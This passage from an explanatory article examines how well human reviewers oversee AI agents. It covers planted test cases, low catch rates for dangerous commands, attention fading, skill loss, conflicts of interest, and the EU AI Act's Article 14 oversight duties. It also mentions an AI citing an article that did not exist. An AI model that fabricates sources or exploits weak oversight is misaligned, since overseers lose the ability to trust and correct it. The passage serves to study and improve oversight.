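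A few planted cases can't measure one person accurately. If the reviewer stops three of 20, her true rate could be from about 5% to 36%. The company would need months of results to judge her, but it could learn much sooner whether its reviewers as a group catch most of the dangerous actions or hardly any. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers may use such records to rate staff rather than to improve oversight. Reviewers who feared for their jobs might then refuse anything unusual to protect their scores.

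Rotation means moving people between tasks, or between working with the AI and without it, before their attention fades. Evidence for it comes from research on vigilance, the boredom of people who supervise several unmanned vehicles, and the flight simulations that included ten minutes of manual work. But the experiment with paid testers suggests that even if breaks restored people completely, they would still catch only about 17% of dangerous commands, as the testers did early in a session.

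To maintain skills over the longer term, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI. The evidence from pilots and doctors makes this reasonable, but nobody has tested whether it helps people oversee agents. The practice would also have to match the job. A programmer who writes code by hand every Friday would keep up a skill that helps in judging an agent's code. The reviewer needs to practise investigating a doubtful refund from the original order and messages, without the agent's summary.

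Another remedy is to choose overseers who do not benefit when the agent's work is approved, as Mitchell and colleagues advise. Most programmers who approve their own agent's requests do benefit, since every refusal delays the task they want to finish. The company's reviewer would also benefit if her manager paid her by the number of customers served.

Training people to notice their own lapses looks less promising. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their programming study. Some had stopped checking on purpose because the task didn't matter. Others realised they had stopped only after something went wrong. One, for example, found that an AI had cited an article that didn't exist. Training might help the first group choose better moments to relax, but the second group had no warning to respond to.

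### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented the bias.

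These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already subject to EU safety laws. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for the products.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers can step in. A company could train its staff and install a stop button without ever finding out how many dangerous actions its staff approve. Regulators or courts might decide that oversight can't count as effective without evidence of how often overseers catch dangerous actions, but the article doesn't set a minimum rate or a way to measure it. Its most specific staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must generally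 confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Airlines face a stricter standard because their pilots have to show in regular simulator checks that they can handle an emergency. Most coding agents, and probably the company's help service, fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 14 wouldn't require even the stop button for them.
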